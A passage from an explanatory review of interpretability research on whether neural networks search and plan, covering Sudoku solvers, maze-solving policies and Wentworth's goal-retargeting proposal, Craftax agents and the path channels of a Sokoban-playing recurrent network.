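The lists describe the neurons less accurately but reproduce the answers better, so a test of the answers alone would have ranked them higher.

Both descriptions record only whether a neuron is on or off, and the researchers had to set each "on" neuron well above the threshold they used to define "on". Without this boost, the replacement changed 13.5% of the answers for the lists and 24.9% for the trees, so activation strength probably matters in a way that neither description captures.

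The axioms also leave the researcher to decide what counts as a match. Palumbo and colleagues tested the well-known explanation of the modular-addition network and found that the explanation's second stage matched perfectly when they treated states with the same later effects as equal, but failed completely when they compared the numbers to one decimal place.

### Candidate digits in Sudoku

In Sudoku, every row, column and 3-by-3 box of a 9-by-9 grid must contain each digit once. People usually track each empty cell's *candidates*, the digits that could still go there.

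Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, trained an eight-layer transformer to write out Sudoku solutions one cell at a time. The network solved 7.2% of new puzzles when the training examples listed cells from top left to bottom right, and 87% when they listed cells in the order a conventional solver had deduced them. It had more trouble finding a cell that was ready to fill than filling it. When it was given the solver's choice of next cell, its accuracy per cell rose from 94% to 99%.

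The researchers then tested whether the network keeps track of candidates. For each empty cell, they had it score the digits and took as many of the top-scoring ones as the solver had candidates. The network's top digits and the solver's candidates overlapped by 93% with 35 cells filled and by 99% with 75 filled. This is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest, because the network's digits come from its outputs rather than its activations, and the test covers only puzzles that it solved. Near the end of a puzzle, most cells have a single candidate, so the overlap shows little more than that the network gets the digit right.

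In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) probed a transformer of the same dimensions. Their probes identified the digit in a given cell only about 80% of the time, but detected with perfect accuracy whether a digit already appeared in a given row, column or box. That information is enough to work out the candidates, because a digit is a candidate for an empty cell exactly when it is missing from the cell's row, column and box.

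They also showed that the network uses this information. When they edited its activations to indicate that the digit it was about to place was already in the target cell's row, column and box, its top choice changed in 99% of cases. When they made this edit in the third or fourth layer, about three quarters of the new choices were legal moves on the real board, so the edit had not simply broken the network.

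In the last layer, a few neurons each detect when a particular cell has only one candidate left and make the network more likely to predict that digit. These neurons apply a fixed deduction rule, but the solutions the network trained on also include guessing and backtracking for positions where no simple rule applies. The neurons can't explain how the network chooses a guess.

### Recurrent solvers that may be guessing

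A recurrent network can keep revising a whole grid instead of filling one cell at a time. The best-known example is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) of 2025, which has only 27 million parameters. It keeps one state that changes quickly and another that changes slowly, and applies the same layers for up to 16 rounds. It solved 55% of a collection of very hard puzzles. A natural assumption is that each round brings it a little closer to the solution.

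Ren and Liu (2026) found in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* that this is true only on average. On a single puzzle, the error usually falls quickly to a fairly low level and stays there for many rounds. Then it either drops suddenly to zero or never reaches zero.

Ren and Liu traced the long waits to false *fixed points*, states that the network leaves almost unchanged even though the grid is wrong. In one puzzle they examined closely, the network reached the solution within one or two rounds when started near the right state, but got stuck when started near the wrong one. The wrong state was also a shallow local minimum in the number of repeated digits, so moving from there towards the solution first increased that number. They add that it would be premature to say HRM minimises this number.

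HRM also failed on some puzzles with a single empty cell. On very easy puzzles, it kept the right answer only about 75% of the time. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data fixed this and raised accuracy on hard puzzles to 59.9%.

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM guesses, and they improved its accuracy by letting it guess more times. They ran it on nine copies of each puzzle with the digits renamed, which doesn't change the logic, and took a vote among the answers. This raised accuracy from 55% to 73.2%. Adding the easier training puzzles and versions of the network saved at different points in training raised it to 96.9%.

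This evidence doesn't fully support the term "guessing". Ordinary deduction also often succeeds suddenly, because one difficult step in a Sudoku can make the rest easy, and extra attempts help any method that can get stuck. The failures on nearly complete grids are more informative, because a network that had learned to apply the rules in general would fill in the last cell.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) instead describes HRM as refining a solution step by step. Freezing the slow state early lowered the share of correct cells by 9.1 percentage points, and freezing it later did less harm. This shows that the later rounds contribute, but an average over many puzzles can't show whether each solution improves gradually or suddenly.

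Rodrigues and Kang's probes detected which cells broke a rule with about 88% accuracy, but removing the probes' directions from the activations did no more harm than removing random directions. HRM may not use this information to check its own work, or it may hold copies of it in other directions. They also found that a simpler recurrent transformer with a single state did slightly better than HRM on Sudoku, so the two-speed design doesn't explain HRM's success.

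*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a model that answers multiple-choice questions without writing out its reasoning sometimes switches answers partway through. On 32% of questions, its leading answer stayed the same for at least three steps and was then replaced by another that lasted. In 72% of these cases, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question. This fits a process that starts from a superficial match and then corrects it, although only 52% of the switches ended at the right answer.

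### Search written out as text

Language models can plan before they write anything, but they can also search in the text they write. In the arithmetic game Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter language model on this game, rewarding it for correct answers in a fixed format. Given the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and the target 28, the model wrote out 40 − 14 − 20, 40 − 14 + 20, 40 + 14 − 20 and 40 + 14 + 20, marking each as "not 28". Then it tried 40 × 14 / 20, marked it "this works" and stopped.

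This is search in the full sense, but the text doesn't show how the model recognises a correct solution. A probe on the activations just before each verdict predicted whether the attempt had succeeded, with over 90% accuracy in most layers. Adding the probe's directions to the activations could make the model accept a wrong solution or reject a right one.

Lee and colleagues suspected that the model compares each result with the target in the prompt. They found that 33 of its 576 attention heads gave the target at least 10% of their attention when an attempt was correct. When they switched these heads off in 300 cases that the model had originally solved, it almost always failed to recognise its solution. Switching off just three of them, all in layer 17, had nearly the same effect. The model then marked correct attempts as wrong and went on searching indefinitely.

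Other small sets of heads had the same effect, so the three heads are not the whole mechanism. A general reasoning model with 14 billion parameters was also harder to disrupt. Even with 351 heads switched off, it usually rejected the correct attempt at first, then corrected itself and accepted it. Countdown is an especially easy case because the target is in the prompt, whereas a model checking a proof has nothing so simple to compare its result with.

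Besides recognising a solution, the model has to pick its next attempt, and the experiments also don't explain how it does this. Huang and colleagues raised overall accuracy from 60% to 65% on Countdown and from 10% to 87% on 3-SAT by training networks to predict several tokens ahead.

### What makes a model turn back

On most problems a model has no target to check its answer against, yet reasoning models often write "Wait" and reconsider. Two studies from 2026 link this to an internal measure of confidence.

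In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) used conversations in which an assistant has to discover a hidden rule for editing paragraphs, such as "include a dash", from feedback of +1 or −1. They took a paragraph written just after the assistant had found the rule, and compared Qwen3-8B's average activations before and after the point where the text satisfied it. The difference gave them a direction in activation space. On competition mathematics problems, the activations fell along this direction just before the model backtracked. Steering them down made backtracking more common, and steering them up made it rarer. Steering up also made the model write shorter code with fewer comments, so the direction probably represents confidence in general.

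Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, found their confidence direction differently, by interrupting three larger models after each proposed answer, asking for a confidence rating from 0 to 9, and comparing the activations for high and low ratings. Steering towards low confidence raised the probability that the next word would be "Wait" or something similar by 36 to 42 percentage points, and steering towards high confidence lowered it by 22 to 34 points. When they kept steering towards high confidence from a proposed answer onwards, the models proposed about four fewer answers and wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens, with little loss of accuracy.

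Low confidence can therefore cause backtracking, but it may not be the usual cause. The models' stated confidence correlated only weakly with whether they stopped at an answer (0.15, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

Much of this backtracking is rechecking rather than a search through different answers. In 84 to 89% of the solutions that Cheng and colleagues examined, the model proposed only one distinct answer and mostly rechecked it, repeating it about five to nine times on average before stopping. However, they looked only at what happens after the model proposes an answer, so the models may still have searched among different approaches before proposing one.

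## Maze networks and the attempt to move their goal

Anyone can change a Countdown model's goal by changing the target number in its prompt. An agent trained by *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts a network so that its actions earn more reward, usually has no input that sets its goal. If it pursues a goal, the goal is somewhere in its weights and activations. John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposes finding the goal there and replacing it with another.

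Wentworth calls this strategy "retarget the search". Researchers would find the network's internal concept of what they want it to pursue, such as the user's intention, and its search process, then make that concept the target of the search. The search has to be *general*, which Wentworth's follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), explains as accepting any goal from a wide range and returning a plan for achieving it. Route-planning software does this for journeys, since the same program handles every destination.

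The strategy assumes that the network has formed a usable concept of the intended goal and that training has given it a general search process with a replaceable target. Researchers would also need to identify both inside the network, and probably to repeat the procedure as training continued. Wentworth doesn't consider the strategy robust enough for a superintelligence, and it doesn't settle which goal to write in. But if it worked, it would no longer matter whether training had instilled the wrong goal.

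### Cheese or corner

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tried something similar on a network that moves a mouse through mazes. The network has 3.5 million parameters and takes an image of the maze as input. Langosco and colleagues had trained it with the cheese always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, so heading for the corner earned almost as much reward as heading for the cheese. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) credits Hubinger with the idea for such a task, and uses a similar maze to study training methods that might prevent a network from confusing the corner with the cheese.

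When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the corner instead. Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner separate at some square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting that it would reach the cheese would be right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was near the corner and near the square where the routes separate.

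Weak evidence suggests that straight-line distance mattered as well as the number of steps. This would be odd for an efficient path-finder, which should use only the number of steps. Leaving out the straight-line distance to the separating square lowered the accuracy by only 0.7 points, and that distance had no effect in three of 13 networks trained with different cheese regions.

### Eleven channels and one edited number

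About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called *channels*, laid out like the picture of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through them and found 11 with high values where the cheese was. They then replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. The most likely move at the separating square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

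A channel that carried only the cheese's position would have given zero in the second case. Another test averaged the change in move probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes. Replacing the 11 channels' values with those from mazes with the cheese in the same place changed the probabilities by 0.88%, and using values from random mazes changed them by 1.26%. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the figures were 0.60% and 0.54%. The original 11 channels therefore track the cheese, but they also seem to carry other information that affects the moves.

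The researchers also edited the channels by hand. They set a single activation in channel 55, one of 32,768 at that point in the network, to 5.5. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went towards the place in the maze that corresponded to the edited number. To measure this, they removed the cheese, targeted every open square in turn and calculated

$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}.$$

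Here $t$ is the number of steps on the direct path to the target, and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the mouse takes the right step from the $i$-th square. $P$ is a kind of average probability per step. In 13-by-13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave a $P$ of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695.

The figures of 0.647 and 0.695 are probabilities per step, not the share of runs in which the edit worked. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would follow a ten-step path without deviating only about 1% of the time, and at 0.695 about 3%. It could also arrive after a detour, so the success rate could be higher. The edits worked best for squares near the route to the top-right corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of the edits, so the network must also track the cheese in ways that the researchers had not found.

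They also tried steering the network with a "cheese vector", which they computed by subtracting its activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, and it often behaved exactly as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the vector had no effect. The vector seems to represent where the cheese is rather than how strongly the mouse is drawn to it, because adding a vector for attraction would probably have strengthened the attraction.

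### A movable target without a search

Mini and colleagues showed convincingly that the network represents a target and that moving this representation can redirect the mouse. They did not trace how the later layers turn the target into a step. A system can be redirected even if it does not search, as when a decoy flare diverts a heat-seeking missile. The edit to channel 55 may work similarly, by making the network process the maze as if the cheese were somewhere else. Wentworth's strategy would have to do more, such as make the mouse seek something other than cheese.

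A program can solve every maze of this kind without comparing routes. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) describes *dead-end filling*, which repeatedly removes any square with only one open neighbour, except the start and the goal. Suppose a maze has the passages S–A, A–B, B–G, A–C and C–D, where S is the start and G is the goal. D is a dead end, so the program removes it. That makes C a dead end, and removing C leaves the path S, A, B, G. If the goal moves to D, the program removes G and then B, which leaves S, A, C, D. The program finds the path wherever the goal is, but it never generates candidate routes, scores them or chooses between them.

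At least one trained network seems to solve mazes by dead-end filling. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) compared a recurrent maze solver, DT-Net, with dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes, some of which contained loops that dead-end filling cannot remove. The two gave the same output 98.8% of the time, including the same wrong answers, at least when the start was itself a dead end. Shared mistakes are much better evidence of a shared algorithm than shared successes, but they are still evidence from the network's behaviour rather than its internal workings. Networks trained on more varied mazes were more accurate overall and harder to match to any known algorithm. Images of how activations change in another recurrent solver, *NeuralSolver* (2024), also suggest that it works inwards from all the dead ends at once.

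Dead-end filling takes in a goal and returns a plan, so some people might call it a search under Wentworth's broad definition. But its goal can only be a square in a maze, and nobody could retarget it to collect keys or avoid red floors.

### Transformers with a map

Other researchers looked for a representation of the maze inside the network, rather than one of the goal. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) gave transformers each maze as a shuffled text list of connections between neighbouring squares, followed by the start and the target. The transformer had to write out the path. Their best model got the path exactly right in 82.4% of new six-by-six mazes and reached the target in 99.2%, sometimes by going through walls.

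Probes on this model could reconstruct most of the maze's walls from the activations at the last position in the prompt alone. They worked best after the second layer. Their average accuracy slightly overstates how much they decoded, because the outer walls are always present and a probe can predict them without using the activations. During training, the probes became more accurate at the same time as the model got better at mazes. Ivanitskiy and colleagues called this "suggestive but incomplete evidence" that the model used an internal map of the walls. Some of their other models solved mazes well even though probes could not read such a map from them.

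A follow-up, *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024), supplied the missing test, using two six-layer models that solved about 95% of mazes. Attention heads in the first layer collect information about the two squares of each connection at the semicolon that follows them, much as Brinkmann and colleagues' network joins the two ends of an edge. The researchers then trained a *sparse autoencoder*, which rebuilds an activation vector from a small number of features, as a transcoder does for a layer's output. They found features for individual connections, and switching one on or off could make the model write a path for a slightly different maze. One model used two features per connection, which may explain why earlier attempts to edit the map with a single probe direction had failed.

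Switching a connection on worked better than switching one off. The models could also use more connections than their training mazes contained if the researchers added them to the activations, but failed if the same connections came in a longer prompt. Their failures on larger mazes may therefore come partly from how they read the connections in the prompt, and not only from how they use their internal map of the maze.

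These experiments establish that the models have a map and use it, but not how they find a route. Brinkmann and colleagues' network climbs back from the goal, but that method would not carry over directly, because a maze square can have several neighbours and nothing marks which one leads back to the start. Starting from the same map, a transformer could merge sets of reachable squares, fill dead ends or follow rules of thumb. Ivanitskiy and colleagues left identifying the method to future work.

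Work from 2026 has not settled the question for other maze solvers either. Ren and Liu found that when HRM, the recurrent Sudoku solver, solves a 30-by-30 maze, it nearly always does so within its first few rounds. They also found that it occasionally gets stuck in a wrong state, as it does on Sudoku. Large models given a picture of a maze seem to search in writing. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) reports that they turn the picture into a text grid and trace paths through it step by step, although this is clearest for the Claude models, whose reasoning the researchers could read.

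### Later attempts to find a goal

Retargeting has proved harder in agents with more varied tasks. *Looking for Goal Representations in an RL Agent* (2024) describes a small agent trained alternately to collect purple keys and blue keys. After each switch, it adapted much faster than it had first learned either task, which suggests that it used most of the same machinery for both. The researchers had not yet found the part that changed.

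*Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (2025) tested Wentworth's idea on a transformer with five million parameters that plays Craftax, a game modelled on Minecraft. The player has to survive, gather materials and make tools, and many tasks depend on earlier ones. Probes could predict which item the agent would gather or make next, but probes on the raw game state did just as well. Steering with the probes' directions did not give the agent new goals.

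Changing the weights worked better. The project trained copies of the agent further with a new reward, such as one given only for killing cows, and then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the five million weights was enough to make the original as good at the new task as the retrained copy. Transplants for two tasks at once mostly worked too. Each new goal required its own training, so there was no common place in the network where a researcher could set an arbitrary goal. The project concludes that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals, and no long-range reasoning that anyone could redirect.

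The Sokoban network is a better candidate for a planner, and researchers can redirect it by editing its plan, but its environment has no alternative goals that they could give it.

### Does training favour general search?

Wentworth's second assumption may be false. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* argues that people expect networks to search because of programmers' habits. Programmers like short programs because their own time is expensive, and search programs are short but slow. Training instead adjusts the weights to make the best use of a fixed amount of computation per forward pass. Any computation the network uses to compare candidates is unavailable for producing a better first candidate.

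A commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* argued that a network might generate ten plans and pick the best, but that most of the skill would lie in generating them. Retargeting the network by changing its final criterion would then only select the least bad of ten plans made for the old goal.

Wentworth answers that efficient search rarely lists whole plans. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, a planner can first look for a route to Sacramento, which is the same kind of problem with a different destination. A search process that calls itself on smaller problems like this needs a replaceable target, so training that rewards solving such problems should favour having one. The search also needs heuristics, but many depend on the environment rather than the goal, so retargeting would leave them intact. In a maze, for instance, the straight-line distance ignores the walls but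 is a rough guide for any start and destination.

Another commenter objected that the most effective heuristics do depend on the goal. The chess program Stockfish uses search, but its methods for recognising a winning position would be useless if the goal were to end up with as many pawns as possible. Someone replied that people worry about more general systems than this. The commenter who had raised the ten plans accepted that a network could be built around recursive search, but still expected trained systems to rely mostly on skills tuned to their domains.

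Success on the mazes in Mini and colleagues' study is weak evidence of search, because the mazes had no loops and a network could solve them by dead-end filling. Mazes should otherwise be a favourable case for Wentworth, since even the sceptical essay makes an exception for random ones. Craftax is closer to the varied environment in which Wentworth expects general search to appear, but the agent there developed separate reflexes. That counts somewhat against the expectation, though only for a small agent in a game where the next useful action is often obvious from the screen.

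## A recurrent network that plans in Sokoban

The Craftax agent could do well by reacting to the screen, which often showed what to do next. In Sokoban, playing this way fails quickly. The player must push four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable long before the player gets stuck. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so computer scientists expect it to be even harder in general than satisfiability.

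In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network to play Sokoban. They used *model-free* reinforcement learning, so they did not give the network the rules of the game or a planning routine.

The design is called DRC, short for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, each holding one number per square of the board. A layer updates every square using the same *kernels*, small grids of weights that combine the values at that square and its eight neighbours. Apart from a crude summary of the whole board, information therefore travels only one square each time a layer runs. One run through the three layers is a *tick*, and the network runs three ticks before each move. It carries its activations over to the next move, so it can continue a calculation.

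After a billion training steps, DRC solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. Three networks designed to imitate a planning procedure solved between 56% and 84%.

### Pauses that buy computing time

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour, saying that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from relatively few examples and do better with more time to compute. To test the last of these, they had trained networks take no action for up to ten steps at the start of a level while repeatedly processing the same picture. DRC then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, which were selected because a weaker network had failed them ten times. The pause did not help a simpler recurrent network whose activations were not laid out like the board.

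Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy and found the same effect. Making it stand still for six steps raised its success on medium levels from 76.6% to 81.3%. The agent also often delays unforced, walking in a loop without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward by 0.1. Most loops begin within the first five steps of a level.

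The loops could be plain mistakes, but several experiments suggest that most of them serve to gain computing time:

- Six forced pauses at the start removed about 75% of the early loops.
- When the researchers replaced a loop with a pause of the same length, the agent went on to follow the same route for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
- They also trained networks that could stand still at a lower cost than moving. The cheaper this was, the more often the agents did it, while the total time they spent looping or standing still hardly changed.

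The extra time mostly prevents hasty pushes. On levels that the agent solved only after a pause, without the pause it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could block the rest of the solution.

*Pacing Outside the Box*, a post from the research organisation FAR.AI, called the network a mesa-optimiser based on such results. A commenter asked what evidence there was that the network used the extra time for search. It might instead be extracting more complicated features of the current position, as a deeper network without recurrence would.

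Bush and colleagues tried to answer this kind of question with levels built around a corridor. One box and one target lie at the far end. A second target lies in the entrance, with a second box next to it and the agent beside that box. Pushing the near box onto the near target looks like progress but blocks the corridor. With corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, the agent needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 extra steps respectively to solve at least half of the levels.

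We'd expect this from a search that works back from the far end, but almost any computation that has to connect the two ends of a corridor would take longer in a longer one, because information crosses the board one square at a time. Researchers had to look inside the network to find out what it computes in that time.

### Reading the plan with probes

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each probe outputs up, down, left, right or, if the event won't happen later in the level, never.

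The probes did far better on the network's activations than on the raw board. To predict what would happen at a square, they needed only a layer's 32 activations at that square, and adding those of the eight neighbouring squares helped little. The network therefore stores information about a square's future at that square. When the researchers drew the probes' predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

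They then made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and read the arrows after each tick. On average across 1,000 levels, the arrows matched the agent's later behaviour better as the ticks went by. Taufeeque and colleagues found that plans also improved during the loops. On a scale where 100 means perfect prediction, plans scored 51 at the start of a loop, compared with 68 at similar times in levels where the agent was not looping. The plans then improved by 0.96 points per step during loops and 0.60 outside them.

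Better features alone could also make predictions more accurate over time, so the way the arrows change is more informative. They often spread forward from a box and backward from a target until the two lines meet, with several routes growing at once. In one level, the arrows first led two boxes to the same target, the only one the first box could reach. Within five ticks, the second box's route led to another target. In other levels, the first route ran through a corridor where the agent could not have got behind the box to push it, and a longer, workable route then replaced it.

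The researchers also tested the network on levels unlike any in training. With no agent on the board, the network still formed routes from boxes to targets, although in some of these levels the routes later vanished for unexplained reasons. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the network found another. When the researchers removed a wall to open a shorter route, the network sometimes switched to it and sometimes kept the old one. These examples were hand-picked from hand-made levels, so they don't show how often the network behaves this way.

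### Forcing the agent to take the long way

To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues made levels with a short and a long route. In one set the routes were for the agent, and in the other they were for a box. They made 25 levels of each type, then rotated and mirrored them to get 200. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations along that route, and its vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

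| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's path, probe vectors | Box's path, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors came from untrained probes and had about the same length as the real ones. They succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely. For the agent's path, the standard deviation across five random probes was above 30 percentage points in every layer. This may be because the levels have only two routes, so anything that steers the agent away from the short one may well send it down the long one. The result for boxes in the third layer is the most convincing, because random vectors almost never worked there.

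Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on standard levels, editing the plan at one square and checking whether the next move there changed to match. For boxes, this worked in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failures were pushes that would have wedged a box against a wall. When they counted a case as a success if any of the three other directions worked, the figure rose to 82.5%. For the agent's own path, the figures were only 7.1% and 20.7%. The agent seems to follow mainly the plan for the boxes.

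So the network represents a plan and acts on it, but it was less clear whether it finds the plan by searching. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for several plans held at once and for a value attached to each, but found neither. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by comparing the values of whole plans.

### Path channels

A year later, the same group reported in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that reading the plan requires no probe, because individual channels, which the researchers call *path channels*, already hold the routes. In a "box right" channel, for instance, a strong activation at a square means that the agent will push a box to the right from there. Some path channels use negative values instead, and most are shifted by about a square relative to the board, but otherwise one can read the plan directly from them.

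The researchers inspected all 96 channels and sorted them by hand:

| Group | Channels |
|---|---|
| Path of a box | 20 |
| Path of the agent | 10 |
| Several directions combined | 29 |
| Next action | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No clear meaning | 21 |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. Some cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. This lets the network plan for two boxes that will cross the same square in different directions. The long-term channel stores the second push until the first is finished, and then the second push transfers to the short-term channel.

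To test the sorting, the researchers erased the information a group of channels had stored from earlier moves and let the network recompute the channels' values from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, and doing it to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. The larger drop could have been due to the larger number of channels, so they also tried random sets of 37 path channels, which still cut the solve rate by 41.3%. The path channels therefore hold most of the information the network needs from earlier moves, though the others hold some of it.

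They then edited the channels to change the agent's next action, and compared the results with those of the earlier probes:

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next action, copied across the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent paths together | 88.1% |
| Box paths | 86.3% |
| Agent paths | 53.2% |
| Earlier probe for box paths | 82.5% |
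| Earlier probe for agent paths | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are weak evidence of planning, because those channels sit just before the output and changing them is almost the same as changing the move itself. For box paths, the channels beat the probe by less than four points, and each figure has a margin of error of two to three points. The probes' scores also come from a separate experiment in 2024. The clear difference is in the agent's path, where the score rose from 20.7% to 53.2%. This probably understates the effect, because the agent-path channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the researchers included moves when it was.

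The paper's explanation is that the probes mixed channels the network uses to choose its moves with channels that only correlate with those moves. A probe is trained only to predict future moves, so it gives weight to both kinds. Adding the probe's vector then changes both, and part of the edit has no effect or does something unintended. The invented robot's activation $B$ is the extreme case, since it predicts perfectly but has no influence. The Sokoban network contains both kinds of channel, so a probe with an excellent score may still point in a direction that is only partly causal.

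### How a route grows from both ends

Once the researchers knew where the plan was, they could look at the weights between path channels and see what one tick does to it. Write $R(s)$ for the "box right" value at square $s$, and $s-1$ and $s+1$ for the squares to its left and right. Much simplified, each update has the form

$$R_{\text{new}}(s) = f\big(a\,R(s-1) + b\,R(s+1) + d\,R(s) + T(s) + E(s) - c\,[U(s) + D(s) + L(s)]\big).$$

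Here $U$, $D$ and $L$ are the values for the other three directions, $T$ adds the contribution of routes that turn a corner, $E$ is the influence of the objects on the board, and $f$ keeps the result within bounds. The real network has several channels for each direction and multiplies several such sums together, but the terms correspond to mechanisms the researchers found in it.

The term $E$ starts a route at both ends, the box and the target. The network's first kernels detect boxes and targets in the picture. They activate squares at a box in the direction of a push, and squares beside a target from which a push would move a box onto the target.

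**Extending.** The terms with $a$ and $b$ make the route longer. A box pushed right from $s-1$ lands on $s$, where the agent can push it right again, so the forward kernel makes activation at $s-1$ support activation at $s$. The backward kernel makes activation at $s+1$ support activation at $s$, because if a push from $s+1$ leads towards the target, a push from $s$ is useful for bringing the box to $s+1$. Turning kernels extend the route from one direction to another, for example from "right" at one square to "down" at the next. They are weaker than the straight kernels, so a route normally turns only where it can't go straight on.

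Suppose a box is on square 1 of a corridor and the target is on square 7, so the agent has to push right from each of squares 1 to 6. The starting kernels mark squares 1 and 6. The next update adds 2 and 5, and the one after that adds 3 and 4, which completes the route. Working from the target alone would take five updates. Brinkmann and colleagues' tree-climbing transformer had to work from one end because the root doesn't show which branch to take, but a box in Sokoban can usually move in only a few directions.

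The same kernels would also extend the route onto the target's square (square 7 here) and beyond it, or into a wall. The network prevents this with negative contributions at targets, walls and squares next to boxes. These contributions come either directly from the picture or from the channels that store object positions.

**Pruning.** These negative values also remove bad routes. The kernels spread negative values as well as positive ones, so when a route runs into a wall, the negative value there travels back along the route and weakens one square after another. In one 20-by-20 level, a route grew backward from the target to a junction, where it could continue straight or turn. The straight branch won at first because the straight kernels are stronger. It continued to a wall, turned, and ended at another wall. Negative values then spread back from the dead end, the straight branch faded,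 and the other branch grew until it met the route from the box.

In this network, a failed branch loses strength until the alternative outweighs it. The network therefore doesn't have to return to the last junction and try the next option, as textbook backtracking does.

To test this account, the researchers made the negative values at the dead end positive. The network then planned a route straight through the wall. They repeated the experiment on cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a negative value. The edit stopped the neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. The lower figure is partly evidence against the account, although the researchers note that negative values in the short-term channels also serve other functions, including competition between routes.

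### Two equal routes

That competition is the last term of the formula. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other, while each supports itself. A small advantage therefore grows until only one direction is left. The long-term channels don't compete this way, so a push planned for later doesn't interfere with one that comes first.

The researchers built a level to observe the network planning. In this level, a box can reach its target by going down and then right or by going right and then down, and both routes are equally long.

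By the second tick, parts of both routes are visible, growing from the box and from the target. On the box's square, "down" and "right" have nearly the same strength. Over the next few ticks, the straight kernels lengthen both routes and the turning kernels turn them at corners. By the sixth tick, "down" has suppressed "right" on the box's square. The kernels keep extending the plan until about the eighth tick, and the effect of the choice spreads along the rest of the route.

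"Down" wins because its self-reinforcing weights are slightly larger than those for "right", not because anything about the level favours it. When the researchers set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active and the network never settled on one, which is good evidence that those weights determine the choice. The experiment also shows the network representing two alternatives at once, which Taufeeque and colleagues had looked for in 2024 without success.

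The chosen route describes how the box should move, so the network must also compute the agent's path. The agent-path channels copy the box's route, shifted by one square because the agent stands behind the box. They also use similar extension kernels to build a path from the agent to the box. Four channels then extract the direction at the agent's current square, and four more copy it to every square on the board, where the output layer uses it. After the agent moves, the new input image causes the network to erase the step just taken and keep the rest of the plan.

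### Larger boards and other networks

If this account is right, it should also predict where the network fails and how to repair it. The network trained only on 10-by-10 boards. On larger ones, Taufeeque and colleagues had found that it solved simple zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 and failed on every larger one, however long it paused first. (The output layer only accepts boards of the original size, so they replaced it with a small probe that reads the next move.)

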